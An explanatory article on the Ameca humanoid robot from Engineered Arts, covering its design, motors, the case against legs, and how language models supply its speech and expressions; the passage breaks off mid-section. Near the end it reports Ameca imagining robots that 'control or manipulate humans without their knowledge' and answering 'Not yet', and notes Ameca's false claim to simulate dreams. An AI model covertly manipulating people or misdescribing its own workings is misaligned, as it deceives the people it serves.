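# Will Jackson on Ameca: an expressive humanoid robot that talks through a language model

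## What is Ameca, and why does its face look the way it does?

Ameca is a humanoid robot that the British company Engineered Arts builds in Falmouth, Cornwall. Its grey silicone face can smile, frown, sneer and raise its eyebrows, and most of the machinery below the face is visible. It stands on a fixed base and cannot walk. Museums, marketing teams and university researchers buy or rent it, and a large language model (an AI system trained on text) can generate its replies in conversation.

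Will Jackson founded Engineered Arts in October 2004. He is from Falmouth, and Vanderkley noted in *RoboThespian with Will Jackson* (2015) that his degree is in 3D design. The company's early work was for British science centres and museums, and included simple mechanical figures that ran on standard industrial controllers. In 2005 it took on a "Mechanical Theatre" for the Eden Project, a visitor attraction in Cornwall, in which three figures would act out stories about genetic modification. The company designed a single general figure, named RoboThespian, that it could reprogram for this job and later commissions, instead of building another one-off set.

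The Science Museum Group's *RoboThespian 3 robot actor* calls RoboThespian the first full-sized humanoid robot to reach commercial production. It winks, rolls its eyes, delivers lines in more than 40 languages, and once officiated at a wedding in China. Engineered Arts' *Degrees of Freedom and Angular Range of Movement*, a diagram of the fourth version, shows electric motors alongside "air muscles", which pull when filled with compressed air. Jackson explained the combination in Wired's *Every Prototype to Make a Humanoid Robot* (2022), a filmed tour of the workshop. A motor with high gearing stays rigid when pushed, but air compresses, so an air-powered limb gives way and is safer around people. He admitted that the movement was also rather jerky.

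The company's other line, Mesmer, was designed to resemble real people. *Small beginnings, endless potential*, Engineered Arts' timeline of its own history, dates the first Mesmer robot it made entirely from scratch to 2018. The robot, called Fred, was made for the publicity campaign of the television series *Westworld*. A Mesmer begins as a 3D scan of a real person and has flesh-coloured skin and wrinkled hands. On one of them, Alfred, staff inserted every hair by hand, including the stubble.

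Ameca came out of the pandemic, when orders for Engineered Arts' other robots dried up. Jackson told Wade, for *Imitation game*, that he put the idle staff onto research. In a normal year they would have been "stuck shipping robots out the door". The project began in February 2021. In Autodesk's *Engineered Arts*, a customer story that promotes Autodesk's design software, Leo Chen, who leads Engineered Arts' American operations, says the work took three months. Jackson told Reuters that the robot had been "15 years in gestation", according to Global News' *Meet Ameca, the remarkable (and not at all creepy) human-like robot* (2021). The two figures can be reconciled, because the company records and keeps every part it makes, including the failures, and Ameca draws on both of its predecessors.

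### The videos and the Las Vegas show

On 1 December 2021 Engineered Arts released a 40-second video in which Ameca seems to wake up, then looks at its hands and at the camera. Global News reported well over ten million views within days. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The television personality Chrissy Teigen shared the video with her 13 million followers, adding a profane refusal that Reilly (2022) quotes in full in *‘You have to distance yourself from it being a human’*. The video reminded many viewers of Sonny, the android in the film *I, Robot*, and Freethink's *Humanoid robots are waking up* reported that the film was suddenly trending.

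A second video shows an employee reaching to touch Ameca's nose. Ameca frowns, then raises a hand and stops the man's arm. Protothema's *A visit to the human factory* (2022), which reprints the opening of a feature from The Verge, quotes one viewer who expected the arm to snap and another who wrote, "I know this is scary, but I love this and I want more." Meanwhile, Jackson was getting angry emails about machines that would one day overthrow humanity, and enquiries about sex with the robots.

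News outlets described the nose video in terms of feelings. designboom's *world's most advanced humanoid robot* said Ameca seemed to become upset, and BBC Newsround's *CES 2022* (2022) told its young audience that the robot gets annoyed. Jackson, however, told Youd, who interviewed him for an aviation trade site, that the company's robots attend to a hand because simple code marks hands as interesting. He said the robots do not understand what they are looking at and have no emotions, and that people imagine much more than is there.

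Engineered Arts first showed Ameca to the public at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas, from 5 to 8 January 2022. It had announced the showing in a press release two days after the first video (Engineered Arts, 2021). Morgan Roe, the director of operations, presented the robot, and Reilly interviewed him there by video call for the technology site CNET. She found Ameca's spoken answers no more troubling than those of Amazon's Alexa, but her eyes kept straying to its face while Roe talked. At one point Roe waved a hand near the robot and it leaned back as if startled. Roe leaned back too and lost his train of thought.

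### Human movement, grey skin

Jackson sees a robot's face as a way to communicate. "The human face is a very high bandwidth communication tool," he told Reuters, meaning that it conveys a lot of information quickly. In BBC Science Focus' *Why do we find human like androids so unsettling* (2022), he said he wanted a machine that interprets a smile as happiness and a frown as disapproval. He thought a screen and keyboard would not be enough for people to really interact with an AI.

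Ameca's face is grey, with no recognisable sex or ethnicity, because Jackson wanted expression "without putting anything else on top of that". Those features would give people something to react to before the robot had moved. The body has human proportions, with the joints in the right places. Engineered Arts lists the first generation at 1.87 metres tall, with an arm span of 1.80 metres. Other parts of the design make it clear that Ameca is a machine. The skull is translucent plastic, the torso is bare metal, and the neck has open space where a person would have a throat. Chen calls the freedom to depart from the human form "very liberating".

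Jackson told Wade that Ameca drew far more reaction than the company's earlier robots because "it's obviously a robot". In his view, people are captivated when something so plainly mechanical does something lifelike.

That may well be right, but the comparison behind it is loose, because Ameca and Mesmer differ in more than their skin. Wade reports that Ameca has a much wider range of facial movement than Mesmer, thanks to additional motors. Ameca also had a very good short film that spread on social media, whereas people mostly met Mesmer robots at theme parks and trade shows. Any of these differences could account for the extra attention. To isolate the effect of looking like a robot, one would need to compare the same mechanism under grey skin and under flesh-coloured skin, and Jackson does not offer that comparison.

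Roe explained the design differently. He told Reilly that Mesmer looks "a bit more sinister", and that with Ameca the company moved back to something "less scary". In the press release he had called the design "non-threatening". Roe's claim is about what kind of reaction people have, while Jackson's is about how much they react. Musk's "Yikes" and Teigen's refusal are good evidence for Jackson's claim but fit poorly with Roe's.

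### Two uncanny valleys

Roe was referring to the uncanny valley, the unease people may feel at something that looks or moves almost, but not quite, like a human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea in 1970. He suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, feel aversion when it comes close to full likeness, and warm to it again only when the likeness is more or less complete. The valley is the dip this produces on a graph of affinity against likeness. Mori thought that movement made it deeper. Wired's film describes two valleys, one static and one for motion.

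This distinction helps explain Ameca, starting with its appearance. When a still figure has nearly human skin, people compare it with real skin and notice the differences. Its designer can make it more realistic until nobody can tell the difference, which is the Mesmer approach, or make it look like something nobody would compare with a person. The company took the second approach with Ameca, pulling it "backwards out of the uncanny valley", as Roe puts it. Ameca's skin is grey, so it cannot look like a slightly wrong version of anyone's complexion.

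A robot that is supposed to communicate by expression has to move realistically, because people won't recognize a smile unless it moves like one. Jackson says in the Wired film that people have a strong sense of biological motion, the way living things move, and very rarely mistake a machine for a living thing. Chen similarly observes in the Autodesk piece that many robots look very realistic until they start moving. So Engineered Arts accepted a less realistic appearance and put its effort into movement. Finding out whether Ameca actually gets across the second valley would take tests with viewers, not just the staff's descriptions of their own robot.

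### The skin and the smile

The company calls its method "animation first". Its engineers record real people with 3D scanners and a version of the dots-on-faces technique that film studios use for computer-generated characters. They work out how the robot should look in motion, then build a mechanism that reproduces it. Engineers usually begin with pivots and milled parts, and Chen worries that they then discover too late that the robot does not move like a human. Simon Osborn, a senior mechanical design engineer, runs a digital model through a full smile to find where the parts collide.

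The moving parts in Ameca's head can easily collide because they must all fit in a space the size of a human head. The loudspeaker is in the chest because the motors and electronics left no room for it near the mouth, BBC Newsround reported. Off-the-shelf driver boards, the circuits that power the motors, do not fit either. Jackson estimates that the company makes about 90 per cent of the parts in Falmouth. In early 2022 a robot took 12 to 16 weeks to build, according to Wired, and cost between $120,000 and $500,000.

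The skin covers the motors and is a layer of silicone that thins to about one millimetre. Silicone that thin tears very easily, so the makers embed fibres and fabric in it, which makes the face a composite material.

The fibres also turned out to help the skin crease. A human smile folds the skin as well as stretching it, for instance at the sides of the mouth, and much of what makes a smile look like one is in the folds. Jackson recalled that it took about ten attempts at a smile, and that the creases there and in the brow were difficult to get right. The team eventually added fibres and other parts on the inside to put the skin under tension. It also studied human faces to get the timing right as the face moves into a smile and back to neutral. The team could not work out one side of the face and mirror it because, Osborn says, people are more asymmetric than they realise and a straight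 copy looks wrong.

The manuals for later versions show how a programmer controls the finished face. Each movement has a number on a fixed scale. For the eyebrows, 0 is scrunched and 1 is raised. For the eyelids, -1 is squeezed shut, 0 is closed naturally, 1 is normally open and 2 is wide open. The nose has a single movement, from relaxed to sneering. Engineered Arts' *Lip Module v2* explains that preset combinations of lip and jaw positions are stored as "poses", which a program can call up at once. The jaw cannot open fully and swing fully sideways at the same time, so if a program commands both, the opening takes priority. Some of these controls have "Mesmer" in their software names, as does the hand, so the grey robot and the lifelike ones evidently share much of their internal design.

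### The neck and the arms

The neck took several attempts. The first design copied human anatomy, with vertebrae and with red cords in place of muscles, but it needed six motors and was enormous. Jackson drew a second version that looked good on paper and gave it to the mechanical team. It barely moved, because the cables followed such a complicated path that friction used up nearly all the motors' power. He had spent three or four months on it, and he started again.

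By the time of the Wired film, the company was on its seventh version and had given up the idea of seven vertebrae because nobody could see them. This seems sensible for a robot meant to be watched, since anatomical accuracy that does not show in the movement only adds weight and friction.

Muscle has no good substitute because it packs a lot of power into a small volume and controls force very finely. Jackson told Youd that no motor or other actuator comes close. The shoulders took about six prototypes and still lack the full human range of motion.

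The company reused an idea from RoboThespian for Ameca's arms. An outstretched arm is heavy, so a motor that holds it up all day has to be either large or highly geared, and high gearing makes the limb stiff. Ameca carries a small compressor, and the compressed air acts as a spring that balances the arm, so the motors have less weight to hold. Osborn says the workshop's general rule is to try springs and counterweights before bigger motors, because small motors can move faster.

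Jackson described the principle to Wade more fully as it works in an industrial arm, a separate product from the same period of research. Air cylinders support the arm's full weight plus a load of up to 10 kilograms, in any position, while electric motors with low gearing move it. Because the gearing is low, a person can push the arm and the motor will yield. The patent Jackson mentioned covers the industrial arm's balancing system, and the load figure is for that arm, not for Ameca.

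### How many motors?

Published counts of Ameca's motors and movements differ, mainly because they count different things. Reilly and BBC Newsround both gave the January 2022 CES figure of 17, which covered motors inside the head. Later that year, Wade reported 52 motors in the whole robot. Engineered Arts' setup sheet for the first generation also lists 52 motors, but 51 "articulated movements", so motors and movements don't match one to one. The second generation has 61 such movements, according to *Ameca*, a page on the company's wiki. The company's later manual lists them as 61 actuated degrees of freedom, a degree of freedom being one independent way in which a robot can move.

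The separate manual pages list 12 degrees of freedom for the lips, 2 for the jaw, 4 for each eye, 2 for each eyebrow and 1 for the nose. These add up to 27, the number that Engineered Arts' *Ameca Desktop* gives for the face of the head-and-shoulders version, which has another 5 in the neck. The later face therefore probably moves in more ways than the one at CES. It is hard to say how many more, since 17 was a count of motors and some of the lip controls combine several motors. For comparison, Jackson said a human face can make about 45 distinct movements.

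Wade also reported that the next generation, due at the end of 2022, was to have almost double the 52 motors, with much of the increase in the hands. The number of movements rose from 51 to 61, or about a fifth, so the second generation fell well short of that plan unless a great many of the new movements use two motors each.

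## Why does Ameca not walk?

Ameca stands on a fixed base, and Engineered Arts has given two reasons for this. One is that walking is hard and legs will come later. The other, which Jackson favours, is that a humanoid is worth its price because it deals with people, which it can do standing still. The two are easy to confuse because the difficulty of walking also makes legs expensive and so a poor investment. If difficulty is the whole problem, Ameca should get legs once the engineering improves, but if customers are paying for conversation, even cheap and reliable legs might add little.

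### Byrun and the treadmill

Engineered Arts had worked on a walking robot before Ameca. People kept asking whether RoboThespian could walk. Its legs were powered, but it could only squat and stand on the spot, according to IEN Europe's *Full-Sized Humanoid With a Biologically Inspired Design*. With a grant from the British government's innovation agency, the company began work on Byrun, a robot meant to walk, run, jump and hop.

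In a post about the project, Engineered Arts said walking robots are "extremely difficult" to create. A person who lifts a foot is in effect falling until it lands, and adjusts the whole body to stay balanced. Humans handle a stubbed toe or stairs by instinct, but engineers have to program a robot's responses. A robot without a cable also has to carry batteries in its torso, which make it top-heavy, and if it falls, about 50 kilograms of metal comes down.

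Byrun's legs had a linkage that spanned both hip and knee, and force sensors that helped keep the centre of mass in a stable position. Air muscles worked alongside series elastic actuators, which are motors that drive a joint through a spring. Engineered Arts' brochure *Byrun Design Preview* explains that air muscles are powerful for their weight and can store energy, but they waste energy in constant repetitive use and are hard to position precisely.

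Ameca's base avoids most of these problems. The robot runs on mains power, drawing at most 400 watts, and its power supplies sit under the stage, as Engineered Arts' *Ameca base setup* shows, so it has no battery to carry. A venue can screw the base to the floor, which leaves very little chance of a fall.

The Byrun post also says that walking robots cost so much to develop that there "isn't really a business case" for them, and that even Boston Dynamics, the American company famous for them, hardly sold any. Jackson's one exception was a walking robot that performs in a show, which he said "must run, jump, hop and leap" to be worth its cost. The brochure adds that people judge a person's age, health and mood from their walk, so a cautious, shuffling robot would not inspire confidence. By that reasoning, a good walk, like a good smile, would help a robot communicate with people.

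With Ameca, the company went back to promising legs. Wade saw a pair of robotic legs on a treadmill in the Falmouth workshop in 2022 and wrote that Ameca would soon have mobility. That November, Stuff (2022) ran a story in which Ameca said it might have working legs within a year. Engineered Arts' *Express, Emote, Impress*, a product page from around late 2023, describes Ameca as modular and says, less specifically, that "one day Ameca will walk".

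### Who pays for a humanoid?

Jackson set out his commercial argument in May 2023 at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in London. *Humanoid robots best suited for interaction and not chores, says robotics pioneer* (Marshall, 2023) reported the talk. Jackson wanted to look at the business case for "anything with two arms, two legs and a head". He ruled out tasks that are technically very difficult but offer little financial value, human value or interaction.

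Jackson said "you don't need a human shape" when automation can do "something super human", and gave washing dishes as an example. Crockery is hard for a robot to handle, and the work is worth little money. A dishwasher already cleans dishes with powerful jets and 90°C water, which is too hot for human hands. A humanoid washing them at the sink would be expensive and would copy the slower method.

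This argument works better for washing dishes than for unloading the dishwasher, another chore Jackson thought unsuitable. Someone still has to take out plates and glasses of different shapes and put them in the right cupboards, and no cheap machine does that. Jackson could still argue that the job is difficult and worth little, but that argument depends on the robot's price, and a robot that also did the laundry and tidied the living room would be worth more.

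Jackson had made a related point about cost to Youd the year before. A car factory can justify an expensive robot because it will help make hundreds of thousands of cars. A humanoid has to spread its cost too, and Jackson's solution was to put it somewhere with lots of people, such as an airport. When asked about uses there, he also gave a technical reason, saying that carrying bags was harder with current technology "but it will get there".

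This explains why Ameca can do without legs, since visitors to a museum or a trade stand come to the robot, but it isn't specifically an argument against them. If a customer wanted Ameca to move around, wheels would be the obvious choice in those places. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency that wants to support work on robot locomotion, concedes that wheels are "astonishingly efficient when the world has already been paved for them".

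Jackson bases his view on long experience of selling humanoids. Engineered Arts installed its first at the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh in 2009, and he told the ICRA audience that the company had "miraculously managed to be mostly a profitable company". That is good evidence that people will pay for a robot that entertains them, but weaker evidence about walking robots, because Engineered Arts has never offered customers one.

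### Muscles and conveyor belts

A year later Jackson gave a blunter version on the Human-Robot Interaction Podcast. In the episode *The New Humanoids*, Bartneck and Allan (2024) asked him and Robert Riener, a robotics professor at ETH Zurich, what humanoids can do.

Jackson thinks the biggest obstacle is still that no actuator matches muscle, including in power for its weight. He points out that when people pick something up from a table, the arm is loose and almost floating as it reaches, then stiffens as soon as the hand grips the object. Many robots have joints with strain wave gears, which are compact and have a high gear ratio, and Jackson says these joints cannot relax like that at all.

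Jackson was impatient with people who expect AI to solve this. "You're not going to make a brick fly," he said, however much AI you throw at it. He is right that better control can't give a motor more power for its weight, but he slightly overstates the case, because control can make up for some mechanical stiffness. Some industrial arms with strain wave gears measure the force at each joint, and their software makes the arm give way when a person pushes it.

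Jackson also argued against using humanoids in factories. A company that wants to move goods 200 metres, continuously and fast, can buy a conveyor belt. A humanoid would be slower than a human porter, and a human porter "wasn't the best way to do it in the first place". For welding, manufacturers use a huge arm that holds a heavy tool in exactly the right place around the clock. He made a similar point about using Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to walk round a power station reading gauges, since the owner could replace the gauges with electronic sensors.

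Jackson called car makers "performative" for demonstrating humanoids on their production lines, and mentioned BMW, Mercedes and a Chinese company. The robots do trivial jobs, such as sticking a badge on a car, that a pneumatic piston does well. He was less critical of Tesla because, although he thought its humanoids were inefficient as automation and that Tesla knew it, he considered its factories a useful place to train robots for other work.

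Conveyor belts, welding arms and remote sensors each do one job well, in a building the owner can alter to suit the machine. These conditions favour a humanoid least. The comparison is harder when the work changes from hour to hour in a place nobody wants to rebuild.

### Riener's reply

Riener agreed with Jackson that a robot built for a single task, such as making milkshakes or cleaning dishes, doesn't need a human form, and that one that only carries things between rooms can have wheels. He even said that humanoids could certainly outperform humans if engineers made them less humanoid, for instance by replacing the legs with wheels.

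Riener disagreed with Jackson about work that varies. A human-shaped machine could in principle work anywhere people can, and it might be worth building for someone who needs help with many different tasks in a complicated environment. Riener said that some tasks are still very hard, such as carrying objects up and down stairs among several other people. He expected machines good enough for this to take "another 10, I would say 20 years at least".

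Aaron Ames, a roboticist at Caltech, makes the same case in Caltech Magazine's *The Internet's Biggest Questions About Robots, Answered by Caltech's Aaron Ames*. He says two legs are harder to build than wheels, but a robot with legs will be much more capable in a world built for people. Boston Dynamics' *FAQ* says the company's original reason for using legs was to make a robot that can "go where people go".

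Riener's argument is reasonable, though it works better against the dishwasher example than the conveyor belt one. A home has stairs, and it has dozens of small jobs that would not each justify a separate machine. But this is an argument for a general-purpose helper. A robot that greets visitors in a museum has one job, so the argument gives Engineered Arts little reason to put legs on Ameca.

### Factories since 2024

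Some of Jackson's remarks about other companies soon became outdated. In July 2024 he asked how many humanoids Boston Dynamics had deployed commercially and answered, "None as far as I'm aware." That was fair, because nobody could buy Atlas, the company's humanoid, at the time. He also said that people were more likely to see the new version of Atlas in a theme park than a factory, which now looks wrong. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled a product version and said that manufacturing would begin immediately, with deliveries scheduled that year to the car maker Hyundai and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and to more customers in 2027. The Robot Report noted a *60 Minutes* segment that showed Atlas at work in Hyundai's plant in Georgia.

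The new Atlas is fully electric. Electric motors fall short of muscle, but they are good enough for a walking robot that a company is prepared to put into production, although Jackson's doubts about matching a human arm still stand.

His remark about Tesla is harder to check. He said that if Tesla were an ordinary customer looking to automate a production line, it would not buy humanoids from another company. Tesla's use of its own robots in its factories doesn't show whether he is right. Hyundai is not an ordinary customer either, because it controls Boston Dynamics, and Google DeepMind presumably wants Atlas for research. The test is whether manufacturers with no stake in a robot maker buy humanoids, and then buy more, because the robots are worth the money.

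There may be such buyers in China. *The Robot Beat* (2026), a news digest, reported in April that the Chinese company AgiBot had shipped its 10,000th humanoid, half of them in the first quarter. Jackson had guessed that there were fewer than 2,000 Spots in the world, and definitely fewer than 10,000, and called that a tiny number for 30 years of research. AgiBot's total shows that the market for humanoids has grown quickly, but not what buyers do with them. The same digest mentions sceptics who ask why a visual inspection job needs a humanoid when a fixed camera and an AI model could do it. This is the same as Jackson's argument about gauges.

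Robots' walking has improved, though unevenly. ASME's *Walking Before They Run* reports that only six of the 21 humanoids in a Beijing half-marathon in April 2025 finished. The fastest fell once and needed three battery changes. The University of Edinburgh's *Challenges facing the next generation of legged robots* reports that researchers writing in *Science Robotics* think legged robots are close to a turning point, but that their cost, robustness and reliability still need work.

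In the Byrun post, Engineered Arts thought that robots walking down the high street were "a way off". On 3 December 2026, one walked in a crowd down Fifth Avenue in New York, according to Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026). Jackson could fairly call this a show, because the robot was there to win people over.

### The 2024 funding and Ami

Engineered Arts had meanwhile made a new promise about walking. In December 2024 it announced that it had restructured as an American company and raised $10 million, bringing its total funding to $16.2 million. Helium-3 Ventures led the investment, and one of its partners, Matthew Bellamy of the rock band Muse, became a board observer. Engineered Arts planned to hire about 20 people in Redwood City, California, where it had opened an office the year before.

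The announcement included a commitment to "enhance dexterity and locomotion" to bring humanoids "closer to everyday functionality". That sounds more like Riener than Jackson. The rest of the announcement is about interaction, and the customers it mentions are a Las Vegas entertainment venue, a drug company that uses the robots at trade events, and a computer museum. The $10 million also had to pay for manufacturing, cloud services and a platform for virtual characters. Jackson had attributed Tesla's lead in humanoids partly to its "deep pockets", and his own company had much less money.

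In May 2025 the promise seemed to have been kept. ICRA's *Confirmed Partners and Exhibitors* lists Engineered Arts as an exhibitor at that month's conference in Atlanta. A version of Wikipedia's *Ameca (robot)* from around then stated that the company had shown a third-generation Ameca there, along with "Ami with its walking capabilities".

The Wikipedia claim was almost certainly a mistake, because Ami has no legs. Engineered Arts lists Ami in its timeline under 2023, among the desktop versions of its existing robots. The company's manual, *Ami Desktop*, describes a head and shoulders that weigh about 8 kilograms and have the same number of movements as the desktop Ameca.

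Jackson's commercial argument supports desktop robots, which keep the face and leave out parts that cost money without adding much to a conversation. Realbotix, a humanoid maker in Las Vegas, has reached the same conclusion. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, reports that the company is taking orders for torsos without arms or legs, to keep them cheaper than walking humanoids are likely to be for some years.

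The full-size Ameca still has no working legs either. Engineered Arts' current manual, *Mesmer Full Size Gen 2*, lists the robot's modules from the brow down to the abdomen, with none for the legs.

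## How does a language model speak through Ameca?

Engineered Arts first sold Ameca as a body for other people's AI. On its product page, the company said the robot's main purpose was to be a platform for developing AI, and told readers "we'll leave it to you" to create that AI. Engineered Arts would build the face and motors, and a university or technology firm would supply the conversational AI.

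The company soon took on part of that job itself. In 2022 it connected Ameca to GPT-3, a large language model from the American laboratory OpenAI. By the third quarter of 2023 the same product page advertised a desktop Ameca that worked with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ChatGPT "out of the box". Engineered Arts now sells the whole conversation system. *Tritium AI*, part of the current manual for the company's Tritium robot software, describes a service that covers speech recognition, the language model, the voice and the facial expressions. Customers pay for all of it from a single balance of tokens.

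### Which models has Ameca used?

The company introduced the GPT-3 version in a video of Ameca talking with its engineers. Roe asked what humanoid robots could be used for, and Ameca suggested helping people with disabilities, working in hazardous places, research and companionship. In *They Put GPT-3 Into That Robot With Creepily Realistic Facial Expressions*, Tangermann found this answer surprisingly coherent. When asked for a poem, Ameca gave a response that included the line "We're not looking to be friends" and hardly sounded like a poem to Tangermann.

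In April 2023 the company showed Ameca speaking English, Japanese, German, Chinese and French in a video. IoT World Today's *ChatGPT Gives Humanoid Robot Ability to Speak in Multiple Languages* reports that GPT-3 handled both the conversation and the translation. The translation service DeepL only detected the language, and Amazon Polly, a speech synthesis service, provided the voices. In IBTimes UK's *Cornwall is home to Ameca*, Roe called ChatGPT the robot's "brain", but the video's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, named GPT-3.

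The company had also tried GPT-4, then only weeks old. It reported that GPT-4 took much longer to process and made Ameca seem less responsive.

Since then, the choice of model has largely passed to the robot's owner. Engineered Arts' *Agents* documents a tool the company released in June 2025 for setting up the robot's side of a conversation. Customers can describe the robot's personality in writing and leave the rest to the company, or choose a model from another supplier.

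Some university laboratories build their own systems. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3, an open model from Google DeepMind, on a computer in the same room as their Ameca. In *PACE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's models. One of these, GPT-5.5-mini, wrote a new personality for the robot after the robot had interviewed the person in front of it.

### From a question to an answer

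Li and colleagues describe their system in enough detail to follow a single exchange.

Microphones in Ameca's ears pick up the question, and a Google speech recognition service turns it into text. The software stops listening while the robot speaks, because otherwise it would transcribe Ameca's own voice and treat it as a new question. As a result, Ameca may not hear a person who interrupts.

The text then goes to the language model together with a prompt, a set of written instructions about the character the model should play. The model produces its reply a piece at a time, so the robot can start speaking before the reply is complete, which shortens the pause.

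Next, a second, faster language model selects an emotion to suit the reply. Ameca has a library of ready-made facial animations for seven basic emotions, and the software plays the one that matches. Meanwhile, Amazon Polly turns the text into speech, which plays through the loudspeaker in Ameca's chest.

The lips have to match the speech, so the software also works out a sequence of visemes, the mouth shapes that go with particular sounds. These can conflict with the facial expression, as when a "p" needs closed lips but a wide smile pulls them apart. Li and colleagues' software gives each movement a priority so that a big expression does not disrupt the lip movements. When Engineered Arts was planning to add cloned voices from ElevenLabs in 2023, it said that they would require extra work to generate the visemes.

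A separate process controls Ameca's eyes. According to Engineered Arts' July 2023 page *Have we cracked AI?*, cameras in the eyeballs send images to face-detection software, and the robot tries to make eye contact with whoever it finds. In the current system, Ameca turns to the person who is speaking and switches when someone else starts.

A lot gets lost when speech becomes text, so the model may receive much less than the robot's face can convey. According to the 2023 page, speech recognition has trouble with sarcasm, tone of voice and context. If someone says "Oh, brilliant" in a weary voice, the model may receive only the two words, and the robot may respond with a delighted smile.

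According to Engineered Arts' *Understanding Tritium*, speech recognition, the language model, the voice and the expressions run in the cloud, while the robot handles real-time control of its hardware. An Ameca with the standard system therefore needs an internet connection to hold a conversation. Kushina and colleagues' robot did not need the internet for its language model, and they gave it a separate microphone.

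### Why did GPT-4 make the face seem less responsive?

The problem with GPT-4 was latency, the delay between the end of a person's question and the start of the robot's answer. Speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis each add to this delay, so a slower model makes the robot answer later. GPT-4 had no direct effect on the motors.

Ameca's face also has to wait for the reply, which determines its expressions. In the 2023 system, GPT-3 supplied the facial expression along with the words, according to a Business Insider report about Engineered Arts. Until the reply arrived, the software had no lip movements to make and no emotion to show. The better model could make the conversation worse, because a face that doesn't react for a few extra seconds looks as if it hasn't heard. The same delay on a screen is a minor nuisance.

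Faster models only partly solve this. Many systems wait for the complete reply and then give it one emotion, which is a poor fit for an answer that opens with sympathy and ends with encouragement. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on another robot, whose face has 29 degrees of freedom. As the language model produces each word or part of a word, their software reads the emotional tone from the model's internal state and adjusts the face. The face first moved after 0.96 seconds, compared with roughly 10 to 26 seconds for methods that put one label on a finished reply. When the tone became more positive or negative partway through a reply, the face changed in the right direction 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

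Liu and colleagues measured those long delays on a small onboard computer without a graphics processor, so the delays don't show how long Ameca typically takes to reply. Jackson put GPT-3's processing time at about two seconds. But the comparison shows that the face can start moving well before the reply is complete.

Voice systems have also become quicker at taking turns. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, from July 2026, describes models that listen and speak at the same time and can say "mhmm" while the other person is still talking. A robot that used one would have a shorter silence to cover.

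### What "nothing is pre-scripted" covered

The caption on the 2022 video says "Nothing in this video is pre scripted" and that the company had given the model "a basic prompt describing Ameca". So nobody had written the answers in advance, but Ameca was working from the company's description when it talked about itself as a helpful humanoid robot. The engineers also chose the questions, and the caption does not rule out several takes.

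People design Ameca's facial expressions beforehand, down to the creases of the smile, so it can give a new answer with an expression an animator has already made. In Li and colleagues' system, software chooses which of these animations to play and calculates new lip movements for each sentence. Other movements follow fixed rules, whatever the conversation is about.

Some conversations with the company's robots have not involved a language model. According to the July 2023 page, visitors might have been talking to a human through TinMan, telepresence software that lets an operator speak through the robot. The company thought a person still made fewer mistakes and had a "better personality". Operators can still switch off the automatic replies and trigger speech by hand, according to Engineered Arts' *Interact with your robot*. A clip of Ameca saying something clever is therefore weak evidence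 about AI unless the company states how it produced the words.

### The eye roll in Geneva

On 7 July 2023, nine robots and their makers held a press conference at AI for Good, a United Nations event in Geneva. A reporter asked Ameca, which was sitting next to Jackson, whether it intended to rebel against its creator. Ameca's eyes rolled to one side, apparently in exasperation. It then said it wasn't sure why the reporter would think that, and added, "My creator has been nothing but kind to me."

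Jackson explained the look in an email to Taylor, reported in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (2023). GPT-3 took around two seconds to process a question and put together an answer. The company programmed the robot to look up and to the left during that time, breaking eye contact as people often do when they think, so that people would not assume it had frozen or hadn't heard them. In Geneva the company used a desktop Ameca and placed it low down, so looking up did not break eye contact and the glance came across as a sidelong look at the reporter.

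Jackson's explanation is convincing because the glance comes before the reply exists, when the software has no answer from which to pick a scornful expression. If he is right, Ameca should have made the same movement before answering dull questions, which anyone with a recording of the whole session could check. Engineered Arts still uses the technique. Its *ElevenLabs agents* says the robot can play a "thinking animation" while the model generates its response.

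Jackson told Taylor that it was easy to imagine the robot functions like a human because it appeared to listen, form an answer and speak. "It does not," he wrote. The warning is fair, but his company had deliberately given the robot a human sign of thinking, and reporters could hardly be blamed for reading it as one. A light that blinked during processing would have avoided this confusion, but it would also have made the robot less natural to talk to, and Engineered Arts is selling natural conversation.

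### Emotions, memory and intentions

"Language models do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad," Jackson wrote in the same email. He added that, as far as he knew, GPT-3 had never shown any hint of agency or sentience.

Ameca's own words often suggested the opposite. In Geneva it said it was very happy with its situation. That April, it said its happiest day was the day it was activated and its saddest moment was realising it could not experience true love as humans do, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teased the Robot with "You Smell"... It Frowned and 'Exploded with Anger'*. Yet Ameca's speaker biography for a conference, also written in the first person, says it has no consciousness or emotions.

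These statements are weak evidence of what happens inside the machine, because a different prompt could easily produce different ones. Some are plainly wrong. Ameca once claimed to simulate dreams by running through scenarios that helped it learn about the world, but GPT-3 was not processing anything between questions.

Jackson and Roe seemed to disagree about memory. "It's a language model, it is not sentient, it has no long-term memory," Jackson told Business Insider in 2023. Roe had said that Ameca could learn from a conversation and remember the one it had just had. Both can be right about remembering, because software can send the earlier part of a conversation back to the model with each new question, so the robot can refer to something from five minutes ago. But "learn" was misleading, because GPT-3 itself did not change, and without a stored record nothing would carry over to the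 next visitor's conversation. Li and colleagues' robot turns what a person tells it into a written profile, which the software can keep and use again.

Jackson's remark about intentions holds up less well today than his remark about emotions. He was talking about GPT-3, which supplied words and expressions for Ameca to perform. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from 2026 describe GPT-6 Pro using tools to carry out tasks, with several agents working on different parts at once. If an intention is a plan that guides what a system does over many steps, it is hard to rule out that such models have intentions. Their success at tasks does not show whether they feel anything.

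With this change, a model can do more than supply Ameca's lines. A customer who uses an ElevenLabs agent can give the agent the robot's capabilities as tools, and it can then decide when to use them.

### A nightmare and a pair of legs

Two of Ameca's answers made the news. It gave the more alarming one at the 2023 robotics conference in London where Jackson spoke on the business case for humanoids. Someone asked Ameca to imagine a "nightmare scenario" in which highly intelligent machines might endanger people. It described a world in which robots could "control or manipulate humans without their knowledge", leading to an oppressive society. When asked whether this was about to happen, it said "Not yet" and recommended using the technology responsibly.

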